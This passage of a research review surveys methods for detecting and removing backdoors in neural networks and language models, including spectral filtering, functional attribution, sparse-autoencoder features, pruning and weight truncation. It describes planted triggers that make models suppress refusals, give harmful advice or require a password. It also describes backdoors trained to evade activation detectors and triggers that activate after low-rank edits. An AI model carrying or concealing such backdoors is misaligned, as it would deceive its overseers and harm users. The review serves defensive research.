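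*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) gave the first theoretical justification for this kind of robust filtering, in a simplified setting. It also showed a weakness when training never stops. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data, so the server must filter out participants using summaries such as their average activations. With 3% of participants malicious, the attack success rate approached 100% within 12,000 rounds under every existing defence tested. Filtering based on SPECTRE delayed this longest, but a little poison got through in each round and the effect accumulated.

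Their remedy is to train a second network on filtered data and stop its training early. The system uses this network only when the main network predicts the attacker's suspected target label. On handwritten characters, this cut the attack success rate by 95% to 99% and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Stopping early helps only if the network learns its ordinary task before the backdoor. It did so when 3% of participants were malicious, but at 25% it learned the backdoor first, so the filtering is still necessary.

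### Spectral detection in code models

Researchers have applied the method to models that read and write code, usually scoring examples on the top 10 singular vectors instead of one. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether using 10 is a good choice. They poisoned models that summarize Python functions so that a trigger in the code made them output a fixed sentence implying the function was safe. The trigger was a fixed piece of dead code, randomly generated dead code, or renamed variables adapted to each function. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

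Le and colleagues then tried 28 combinations of settings against each of nine attacks. They varied the number of singular vectors, the model that supplied the activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of the data they deleted (10% or 15%).

| Trigger | Poisoned share | Success, usual settings | Success, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed code | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
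| Random code | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Random code | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adapted names | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

In the other four scenarios, the success rate was zero with either choice. Le and colleagues count the usual settings as suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, so at least one of those six must be a scenario where the backdoor failed with both choices. They identified the best settings by retraining and measuring the attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger.

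The number of singular vectors mattered most when poison was scarce. With 1% of the data poisoned, using 10 or more vectors left the attack with an average success rate of 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for three or fewer. This fits the theory, since scarce poison adds little variance. Le and colleagues recommend using few vectors when poison is plentiful, but the evidence for this is weak. At 5% poison, the average success rates were 75.9% with few vectors and 82.2% with many. At 10%, they were 90.1% and 91.7%. Both differences are well within the margins of error.

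A limited test on the newer Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters and 1% poison, showed a similar pattern. Using 50 vectors instead of 10 cut the success rate from 100% to 50% for random code and from 25% to 12.5% for adapted names. The rate for fixed code stayed at 100%.

Researchers often judge these defences by recall, the share of poisoned examples that a defence catches, because measuring it doesn't require retraining. Le and colleagues found that recall was only weakly related to the success of the defence (a rank correlation of 0.31). The share of the remaining data that is clean was more strongly related (0.76). At 5% poison, the correlations were −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for the clean share. This gap is puzzling because, for a given amount of poison, both measures depend almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the defence missed, so they should rank settings in nearly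 the same order. Computing either measure requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

### Do poisoned examples have to stand apart?

All these methods assume that clean and poisoned examples separate somewhere in activation space. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this isn't guaranteed, because without assumptions about what natural data look like, a trigger is just another feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing any labels, and the trained network became more likely to predict "cat" for any picture with a hat. Some triggers work even without tampering with the training data. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball".

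A detector that looks for unusual groups could therefore flag a rare but legitimate one or miss a trigger that resembles ordinary variation. Attackers have also designed backdoors to keep the activations of poisoned and clean examples from separating.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average output on examples with a given feature when the training set contains $k$ other examples with it. The strength of the feature is $g(k+1) - g(k)$, the effect of adding one more. A successful backdoor's trigger must be strong at some value of $k$, because it has no effect when $k$ is zero and produces the attacker's chosen output once the attacker has added enough examples. The defence estimates how much each training example affects the output on every other one, then looks for a group whose members strongly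 reinforce each other.

They compared this with the spectral methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on triggered images after retraining, so higher is better. A network that ignored the trigger would score about 85%.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, wrong labels, first attack | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 85.1% |
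| 1.5%, wrong labels, second attack | 49.6% | 78.2% | 45.3% | 84.1% |
| 5%, wrong labels, first attack | 12.9% | 13.6% | not reported | 83.1% |
| 5%, true labels | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 84.8% |
| 10%, true labels | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 84.7% |

SPECTRE did worse than the simpler method in all six experiments that included both, the opposite of what its designers found. Khaddaj and colleagues used a smaller, nine-layer network and more poisoned images (750, or 1.5% of CIFAR-10), which could have affected the outcome. The results still show that neither method's record on a few standard attacks guarantees that it will work on others.

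The strongest-feature defence required training 100,000 networks on random parts of the data for each experiment. Its assumption failed at first in one of the 5% experiments. Even a random half of the data contained so much poison that adding more changed nothing, so the measured strength was zero. Using random 30% subsets fixed this. An earlier defence based on how groups of examples affect the model's behaviour did about as well in six of the eight experiments.

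### Detection without activation patterns

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids the separability assumption by not examining activations. Its method also works on a finished model, and the defender needs the weights and a small trusted set of inputs that the model handles normally, but not the training data. The method flags suspicious inputs as they arrive but doesn't remove the backdoor.

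The idea is that two inputs that rely on the same internal machinery should suffer together when that machinery is disturbed. The defender makes many slightly altered copies of the model, using a random process that keeps the weights close to the originals. For each copy $w$, the defender records the loss $\ell$ on every trusted input $z$ and on the new input $x$. Since the correct answer for $x$ is unknown, its loss is measured against $\hat y$, the answer that the original model gave. The basic score is the average correlation over the trusted set $T$:

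$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z \in T} \operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big).$$

For example, if damaging a wing detector raises the loss on ordinary photos of planes, it should also raise the loss on a new photo of a plane. But it should have little effect on the loss for a photo of a horse that the network calls a plane because of a trigger, so that photo gets a low score.

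Keenan and colleagues tested the method on networks from BackdoorBench, with seven attacks and four image datasets. They used a rating that is 0.5 for a defence with no effect, rises as the attack success rate falls, and drops with any loss of clean accuracy. With 5% of the data poisoned, their best version for inputs that arrive one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. Adversarial Neuron Pruning averaged 0.80, with 0.93 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.59 on Tiny ImageNet. When the defender could compare all the test inputs, the new method reached 0.97. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the one-at-a-time version scored only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative.

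These ratings make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Keenan and colleagues flagged inputs using whichever cut-off gave the best rating in each case. They did the same for rival detectors, but pruning methods had no such advantage.

For language models, the researchers measured the probability that a detector rates a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply with a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and the new method scored between 0.987 and 1.000. On a subtler Gemma backdoor, triggered by biographies of software engineers, it scored 0.982, while the best of four activation-based detectors scored 0.761. A third backdoor came from training that also penalized differences between clean and triggered activations. The new method scored 1.000 on it, and the best alternative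 scored 0.910. But that training aimed to fool detectors that read activations, so the result doesn't show how the new method would perform against an attacker trying to evade it.

The method is slow. Checking one input took about 12 seconds for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama on a high-end graphics processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags. The trusted set can be small, and 50 images were enough in one test. But it has to be reasonably clean. When 5% of it contained the same trigger, the previously most accurate version's detection score on one image backdoor fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

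Keenan and colleagues' explanation for why the method works is another version of the idea that backdoors sit in quiet places, in this case directions in weight space along which a small change barely affects the loss on trusted data. They argue that a backdoor has to use these flat directions because relying on sharp ones would disturb ordinary behaviour.

They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the curvature in every direction. For clean inputs, 90% of the squared gradient lay in the 208 sharpest directions. For triggered inputs, 90% lay in the 1,605 sharpest, about 13% of the total. The backdoor did spread into flatter directions, but most of its gradient was not in the flattest part of the space. The network had also learned its ordinary task before the backdoor was added, which may have pushed the backdoor towards directions that the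 task did not need. A flat direction can involve small changes to weights throughout the network, including those of its most active neurons, so pruning dormant neurons would not necessarily remove the backdoor.

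## Tracing and pruning backdoors in language models

A backdoor in a language model has to recognize the trigger, carry that information through dozens of layers and then change a whole stretch of text, while one in an image classifier only has to change a single label. Different parts of the language model may handle each step. In 2026, researchers traced these steps one by one, which gives more direct evidence of where a backdoor is than pruning does.

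### Language-switching backdoors in Gaperon

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters from the French research institute Inria. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training. Three Latin-sounding words make the model continue an English text in French, and three others make it continue in German. The backdoors work up to 99% of the time.

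In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the triggers use the attention heads that normally control the model's output language. They used activation patching, which copies part of a network's activity from one run into another. They gave the model an English passage followed by a fake Latin trigger, then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. If a French continuation became more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. To find the ordinary language heads, they left out the triggers and copied in head outputs from French passages.

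They then compared the ten most influential heads of each kind using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. For two lists of ten that share $x$ heads,

$$J = \frac{x}{20 - x}.$$

Across the three models and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. The influential heads cluster in the later layers, which makes some overlap more likely, but even random lists drawn only from the last third of the network would share about 0.3.

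The shared heads also behave similarly after a trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output of each model's most influential shared head in these two conditions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of six cases, and 0.13 for French in the smallest model.

Removing the shared heads made all three models worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. It had almost no effect on the two larger models' French predictions in either situation, perhaps because they learned so much French that they have other ways to produce it. A defender who pruned these heads would damage the model's ordinary German and probably leave the French backdoor working.

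Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model and found a signal that seems to avoid the model's ordinary representation of French. They divide its path into three stages (counting layers from zero):

1. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the text. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect.
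2. The signal travels through the middle layers at that position.
3. The feed-forward block in the last layer, layer 31, turns the signal into a preference for French words. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

To follow the signal, Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that use a layer's activations to predict whether the text is French or English. The probes recognized ordinary French in every layer. After the trigger, they classified the text as English from about layer 17 to layer 26, even though the model was about to write French. The researchers conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's own French–English direction.

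The evidence that the trigger's signal is orthogonal to a French–English direction is weak. The difference between French sentences and their English translations pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In the middle layers, the direction varied between sentence pairs, so there was no stable French–English direction. The evidence is stronger that language probes miss the signal and that the trigger's effect depends on it. Disrupting the last position at any of the layers tested removed about 95% of that effect, but it could also make the output incoherent, since the model uses the same position to predict the next word.

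The two studies, which come from the same laboratory and use the same model, are largely consistent because they describe different parts of the path. The trigger signal can go undetected by language probes in the middle layers and still reach the components that ordinary French uses. Kulumba and colleagues also found that the last layer handles triggered and ordinary French in the same way. However, three of the shared French heads are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no component that strengthened the signal. This discrepancy may arise because the studies disrupted the trigger differently and measured different outputs.

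Neither study measured how active or variable these parts are on clean text. A direction that language probes can't detect could have high or low variance, so the middle stretch where it is hidden from them isn't evidence that backdoors hide in low-variance subspaces. The model also uses the shared heads for ordinary text, so they are clearer evidence against the idea that hidden behaviour sits only in parts with low activity or variance.

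### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to break the path into smaller pieces called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction in activation space, so researchers can remove it from the activations or add more of it.

They first looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. They then removed these features to see whether the model stopped switching languages.

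Only edits to the running vector controlled the output language. Removing selected features from it cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%, and German from 92% to 0%. Adding one feature to clean prompts made 89% of them continue in French. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but adding it produced French on only 1% of clean prompts, and removing the features selected in that test did not reduce the trigger's effect.

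This result is a problem for fine-pruning, which targets neurons that behave like these detectors. Removing the detectors won't disable the backdoor if they aren't what changes the output. However, the experiment removed features from only one layer at a time, and pruning detectors throughout the network might have a larger effect.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed the triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know them. These autoencoders still contained features that could switch 91% of clean prompts to French and 93% to German. Removal worked less well, with the best results in layer 26 being drops from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. In layer 15, they couldn't test removal with the features that worked best on clean prompts, because passing the activations through the autoencoder had already largely stopped the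 backdoor. The test was only partly blind, since the researchers used triggered prompts to score the features.

### Features shared by many backdoors

A defender wouldn't need to know a particular trigger if different backdoors used the same features. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, report that many do. They planted seven backdoors in Qwen3-8B and gave each backdoored model and the clean original the same triggered prompts. For each autoencoder feature $i$, they calculated the average change in activation,

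$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\big],$$

and kept the ten features that changed most. They did this for three of the backdoors and found five features that made the top ten for at least two of them. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features in total, so this much overlap is very unlikely to be chance.

They then suppressed each of the five features in turn on triggered prompts to see whether the backdoor stopped working, and amplified each on clean prompts to see whether the planted behaviour appeared without the trigger. The table gives the best result among the five features for each backdoor.

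| Backdoor | Helped select the features? | Drop in attack success when suppressed | Clean prompts showing the behaviour when amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | Yes | 98% | 72% |
| Prints a fixed threatening sentence | Yes | 100% | 98% |
| Refuses to help without a password | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses harmless requests | No | 100% | 39% |
| Gives harmful advice when a country is named | No | 81% | 78% |
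| Misjudges sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | No | 96% | 91% |
| Misjudges sentiment, planted by editing weights | No | 42% | 30% |

Unlike a usual backdoor trigger, the password restores the model's normal behaviour. Amplifying a feature unlocked the model without the password, but suppressing one did not lock it again.

No single feature worked for every backdoor. One feature stopped all the refusals of harmless requests but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. Choosing the best feature for each backdoor requires its trigger, so a defender without one couldn't expect results as good as those in the table. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't compare the five features with randomly chosen ones. Pushing a model's activations hard in any direction can disrupt its output, which could account for part of the drop in attack success. Such disruption is less likely to explain the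 amplification results, because amplification had to produce a specific behaviour.

The features came from public autoencoders that other researchers had trained for these model families, so they probably describe directions the models already used before they were backdoored. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the features as a switch between modes of behaviour. If that's right, these backdoors reuse mechanisms the models already had, much as the Gaperon triggers reuse language heads.

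The proposed defence, concept ablation fine-tuning, blocks the shared directions during fine-tuning so that training can't easily build a backdoor from them. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor from 95% to 3% and of the country backdoor from 89% to 2%. It was much less effective on Gemma-3-4B, where the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Refusal backdoors were generally harder to suppress. The defence protects a developer who fine-tunes on data that may be poisoned, but it doesn't repair a model that already has a backdoor.

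Mahmoud and colleagues checked the defence for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and found similar average scores with and without it. But two of the five models scored about 25% either way, about what guessing would score on four-option questions, so the exam couldn't have revealed any damage to them.

The shared features transferred poorly to the backdoor planted by editing weights, and a detector built from features of the harmful-request backdoor did little better than chance on it. The shared features failed completely on an "inductive" backdoor. Its training examples paired the year 2027 with Israeli food and other years with dishes from elsewhere, and the model then favoured Israel in unrelated answers whenever the prompt was dated 2027. Only two features controlled this behaviour, both specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects, so an auditor who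 monitored only the shared features would miss such a backdoor.

### Pruning about 800 backdoored models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested pruning on a much larger scale in *ToxScreen*. They planted backdoors in six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, producing about 800 backdoored versions. Some backdoors suppress refusals, so the model answers harmful requests when the trigger is present. Others make the model answer in a strongly negative tone, label harmful prompts as safe, or disparage a particular person.

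The researchers expected pruning to remove backdoors before general skills, because a model learns its general skills from an enormous range of text and a backdoor from a narrow set of examples. They tried five strategies: removing attention heads, feed-forward layers, the smallest weights in the whole network, the smallest weights within each layer, and random weights. They applied each strategy at pruning levels of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%.

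| Backdoor and pruning | Attack success | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression, no pruning | 21% | about 58% |
| Refusal suppression, 50% of heads or feed-forward layers removed | 10% (heads), 7% (layers) | 43–45% |
| Negative tone, no pruning | 46% | 58% |
| Negative tone, 50% of heads or feed-forward layers removed | 26% | 44% |
| Negative tone, 90% removed | 61–81% | 24% |

At 50%, the models kept about three-quarters of their MMLU score, but this overstates how much ability survived because guessing alone gives 25%. Measured from that baseline, a fall from 58% to 44% leaves about 58% of the original ability. The refusal backdoors kept only 33% to 48% of their strength, so they weakened faster than ability. The negative-tone backdoors kept 57%, so they weakened at about the same rate as ability.

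This counts against using one pruning rule for all backdoors. If a defender pruned a model with a negative-tone backdoor and stopped when ordinary performance began to suffer, as in fine-pruning, most of the backdoor would remain. Pruning further would ruin the model without removing the backdoor. The defender also can't choose a procedure to suit the backdoor without already knowing what kind it is. Even for refusal suppression, halving the attack success rate while losing two-fifths of the model's ability is a poor result.

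The differences may also reflect what a model must do for each backdoor to count as successful. Refusal suppression succeeds only if the model writes an answer that a classifier recognizes as carrying out the harmful request, which a badly damaged model may be unable to do. For negative tone, the model only has to produce text that a language-model judge rates as strongly negative. At 90% pruning, the models scored no better than chance on MMLU, and the judge may have mistaken broken text for negative text. Hughes and colleagues don't report how often the pruned models sounded negative without the trigger, so the rise to 61–81% doesn't prove that the backdoor grew stronger.

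The refusal backdoors were also weak before pruning. Their average attack success rate was 21%, so many barely worked, and some of the models answered harmful requests even without the trigger. The results for random pruning, which would show whether the backdoors were simply fragile, are not reported separately. None of the five strategies selected parts by their activity on clean data, so the experiment tests whether backdoors are generally easier to prune than ability, but doesn't directly test pruning by dormancy.

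Hughes and colleagues also trained "ghost" backdoors with a penalty for changing the model's output or its activations in the first half of the layers on clean inputs. The penalty pushes the backdoor towards changes that ordinary inputs don't reveal. Negative-tone backdoors still formed, with an average success rate of about 68% with the trigger and 3% without it, excluding one model that the training ruined. Refusal backdoors mostly failed, averaging about 9% compared with 39% for ordinary training. Whether an attacker can hide a backdoor on clean data therefore seems to depend on the behaviour it triggers. There are no pruning results for the ghost models, so it's unclear whether hiding a backdoor this way makes it easier to prune.

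### Six ways to prune attention heads

In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) tested six pruning rules, including one based on low variance. They trained BERT, an older language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. A rare sentence structure triggers one of two backdoors, and a writing style, such as that of the Bible or poetry, triggers the other. Both triggers make the model label negative reviews as positive.

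The low-variance rule removes the attention heads with the lowest variance in each layer. The share removed rises from 20% in the early layers to 80% in the deepest. The gradient rule removes heads whose weights have little effect on the error on clean data, and a variant adds a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The Bayesian rule removes the heads with the lowest uncertainty when random parts of the network are switched off. The reinforcement-learning rule usually removes the head with the lowest variance but sometimes picks one at random. The last rule combines several models, each with randomly chosen heads removed. All the defences include fine-tuning on clean reviews.

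The table gives the share of triggered negative reviews that the model labelled positive, so lower is better. It includes PURE, an earlier method that also prunes heads by variance and then adjusts how the remaining heads distribute their attention.

| Defence | Sentence-structure trigger | Writing-style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning only, higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
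| Gradient | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Gradient with penalty | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Low variance | 37.4% | 33.0% |
| Random, combined models | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Bayesian | 37.4% | 29.5% |
| PURE | 34.5% | 29.5% |

The low-variance rule did no better than random removal. The comparison is imperfect because the random method combines several models, but it gives no evidence that low-variance heads were the right ones to cut. PURE and the reinforcement-learning rule, which also use variance, did 2 to 4 points better than random removal, but they also differ from it in other ways, and some of the gaps are within the margins of error.

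Pruning itself also added little. Fine-tuning alone, at a higher learning rate, beat five of the six pruning rules on sentence structure and matched the best one on writing style. All the methods kept accuracy on clean reviews above 90%.

Every method left at least 28% of the triggered negative reviews mislabeled. Some of these errors may not come from the backdoor, since a model without one would probably also misclassify some film reviews rewritten as Bible verses. Chapagain and colleagues don't report the error rate for such a model, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor remains.

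### Pruning neurons that respond to trigger-like inputs

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, got much better results without using low activity to choose neurons. Their method, DeCNIP, searches for a string of text that acts like the trigger, then weakens the neurons that respond to it. (This is a different group from Li, Jiang and Yi, who pruned image-network filters with unusually large weights.)

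The search starts with three exclamation marks and replaces one token at a time to find a string that makes the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. Li and colleagues chose this goal because, in the middle layers of two backdoored models, the trigger moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for ordinary requests. The backdoor therefore worked at least partly by making harmful requests resemble ordinary ones in the activations passed to later layers, which is hard to reconcile with a backdoor confined to unused parts of the activation space.

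DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with the string, $A_{\text{trig}}$, with its average on harmless and harmful requests without it, $A_{\text{normal}}$. It selects a neuron if both averages are positive and

$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda.$$

In some weight matrices, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose average activation changes sign and shifts by more than $\eta$. For Llama-2-7B, $\eta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.25. A neuron that rises from 6 to 8 is selected because its gain of 2 units, or 33%, exceeds both thresholds. One that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 is not selected because it gains only 0.8 units, even though its activation is nine times higher. The rule can therefore select highly active neurons and miss less active ones with larger relative increases.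 DeCNIP multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small factor (the paper gives both 0.01 and 0.1) instead of deleting them. On average, it changes about 0.1% of the neurons.

Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on five models with four backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. They compared it with seven other defences, and the table below includes the most relevant of these. The averages are recalculated from the results for each attack, because some of the printed averages for DeCNIP don't match them. The last column is a rating of conversation quality out of 10.

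| Defence | Attack success, two Llama models | Attack success, Gemma and two Qwen models | Conversation score, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 54.2% | 6.4 |
| Pruning designed for compression | 29.0% | 30.4% | 5.0 |
| PURE | 39.9% | 26.5% | 3.1 |
| Gradient-based head pruning | 39.0% | 25.8% | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning on safety data | 53.4% | 2.1% | 6.4 |
| DeCNIP, strings found by the search | 4.9% | 2.3% | 6.2 |
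| DeCNIP, attackers' original triggers | 5.3% | 0.7% | not reported separately |

The compression method scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical activation feeding it, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. This makes it the closest method in the comparison to pruning quiet parts. It cut the attack success rate by about half overall, far less than DeCNIP did, and damaged Llama-2-7B more. The two head-pruning methods, which came from work on BERT, damaged Llama-2-7B even more. Fine-tuning on safety data nearly matched DeCNIP on the Gemma and Qwen models, so DeCNIP clearly outperformed fine-tuning only on the Llama models.

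The strings the search finds may not be triggers in the usual sense. Most are gibberish that doesn't resemble the original triggers but works about as well. Hughes and colleagues tried similar searches on their own backdoored models and never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that get a model to answer harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. Li and colleagues don't report whether their strings also work on models without a backdoor.

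The original triggers rarely work after pruning, which suggests that the method removes the backdoor anyway. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the models in that row of the table were pruned using the strings from the search or the original triggers. The result shows that a defender can remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger only if the pruning used the strings from the search.

The selection rule can also pick the wrong neurons. Suppose a neuron averages 1 on harmless requests and 5 on harmful ones, with or without the trigger. Its normal average is 3, so DeCNIP records a rise of 2 and selects it, even though the trigger has no effect. Such a neuron might help the model recognize harmful requests. The tests cover conversation, coding and everyday instructions, but not whether the pruned models still refuse harmful requests without a trigger.

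### What each defender has to know

The methods differ as much in what they require as in how well they work.

| Method | What the defender needs | What the defender can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Head pruning, Chapagain and colleagues | Labelled clean data for the model's task | The trigger, the planted behaviour, a clean copy of the model |
| Pruning in ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues | The weights and a test of general ability | The trigger, the training data, a clean copy of the model |
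| DeCNIP, Li and colleagues | The weights, harmful and harmless requests, a way to recognize the planted behaviour | The trigger (in principle), the training data |
| Shared features, Mahmoud and colleagues | An autoencoder for the model, plus clean and deliberately backdoored models for finding the features | The attacker's trigger and poisoned data |
| Removing features from the running vector, Antoun and colleagues | An autoencoder and triggered prompts | A clean copy of the model |

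DeCNIP's search keeps a string only if it works at least 90% as well as the attacker's original trigger. A real defender couldn't calculate that threshold and would have to pick a cut-off without it. The experiments don't show how much that would hurt performance.

DeCNIP also requires the defender to know what behaviour to look for. All four attacks in its tests suppress refusals, and in ToxScreen this kind of backdoor weakened faster than general ability. To use DeCNIP against a backdoor that changes the tone of answers, a defender would have to suspect that behaviour and replace the harmful requests and the search goal with suitable ones. A search for a three-token string might also fail when the trigger is a writing style or a topic. Pruning by variance or weight size does not require the defender to suspect a particular behaviour, but it was much less effective in these experiments.

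## Removing directions and singular components from the weights

A backdoor may lie along a direction shared by thousands of neurons, so pruning whole heads, layers or neurons is a coarse way to remove it. A defender who has the weights can instead edit the matrices so that they stop reading from, or writing to, a chosen direction. Researchers describe several such edits as "spectral" or "low-rank", but the edits remove different things.

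### Four operations

Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots,$$

where component $i$ has strength $\sigma_i$, reads along $v_i$ and writes along $u_i$. A defender can then do any of the following:

- Cut the small singular values, keeping the strongest $k$ components: $W' = \sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. This is also called truncation or low-rank approximation.
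- Cut the large singular values and keep the rest: $W' = \sum_{i > k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Defenders usually apply this to something smaller than a whole matrix, such as the change that fine-tuning made to it.
- Project out low-variance activation directions. If the columns of $Q$ are the directions along which clean activations vary least, then $W' = W(I - QQ^\top)$ ignores whatever arrives along them. A careful version adds the average signal along those directions back to the bias, since a constant signal has no variance but may still matter.
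- Project out a direction estimated from triggered inputs. If $\mu_t$ and $\mu_o$ are the average activations with and without the trigger, let $b = (\mu_t - \mu_o)/\lVert \mu_t - \mu_o \rVert$. Then $W' = (I - bb^\top)W$ can't write anything along $b$.

### A backdoor that truncation removes and one that it leaves

A component adds $\sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)$ to the output along $u_i$, so its effect depends on the input as well as on its strength $\sigma_i$. A component of strength 0.2 contributes 10 when the input's projection onto $v_i$ is 50, while one of strength 5 contributes only 5 when the projection is 1. Truncation ranks components by strength alone, so it removes the first one.

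Suppose a matrix has just these two components. Clean inputs have a projection of 1 or −1 on the strong component and almost none on the weak one. One attacker's trigger creates a projection of 50 on the weak component. Another attacker's trigger raises the projection on the strong component to 4, which raises its output from 5 to 20. Any output above 10 on that component causes later layers to produce the backdoor behavior.

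| Operation | Backdoor in the weak component | Backdoor in the strong component |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the small singular value | Removed | Left in place |
| Cut the large singular value | Left in place, clean behaviour lost | Removed, clean behaviour lost |
| Project out the low-variance direction | Removed | Left in place |
| Project out the trigger's direction | Removed | Removed, clean behaviour lost |

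Even a defender who knows the trigger can't remove a backdoor without disrupting ordinary behaviour that uses the same direction. Here, unlike in the earlier two-neuron example, removing the component with the small singular value has the same effect as projecting out the low-variance direction, because that component takes its input from that direction.

An attacker can also exploit truncation. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that become active only after someone applies a low-rank approximation to the network.

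### Truncation can bring out rare knowledge

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) ran the best-known truncation experiment on language models in *The Truth is in There*, though it did not involve backdoors. Their method, LASER, keeps only the strongest components of one weight matrix at a time. They chose the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction $\rho$ of components to keep by trying many combinations on a validation set and picking the one that gave the most correct answers.

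In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the best single cut raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0% without any training. Perplexity on the model's training data rose only from 4.8 to at most 5.0. The gains came mostly from cuts to feed-forward matrices in later layers, while the same cuts in early layers did harm. Llama 2's accuracy on the same questions rose much less, from 35.6% to 37.6%.

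The model mostly recovered facts that its training data seldom mentioned. To find out what the discarded components contributed, Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only those components in the matrix. It answered with common words such as "the" and "of", or with a wrong answer of the right type. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) relates this to word statistics. The full model tends to predict a generic word that often follows the previous one, but truncating feed-forward layers lets it infer the answer from the context.

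This is nearly the opposite of what the hiding-place idea predicts. The rare knowledge survived in the strong components and the weak ones were masking it, so truncation exposed a latent capability instead of deleting it. A backdoor learned from a few hundred examples might survive in the same way, but the LASER experiments did not include one. The search for which matrix to truncate, and by how much, also relied on correct answers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no equivalent way to find the truncation that would disable a backdoor.

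LASER had mild side effects, while Staats and colleagues measured damage when they removed small singular values. These results are consistent because LASER was applied to one matrix, selected because cutting it gave good results, while Staats and colleagues cut every matrix of a given type.

### No direct trial in backdoored language models

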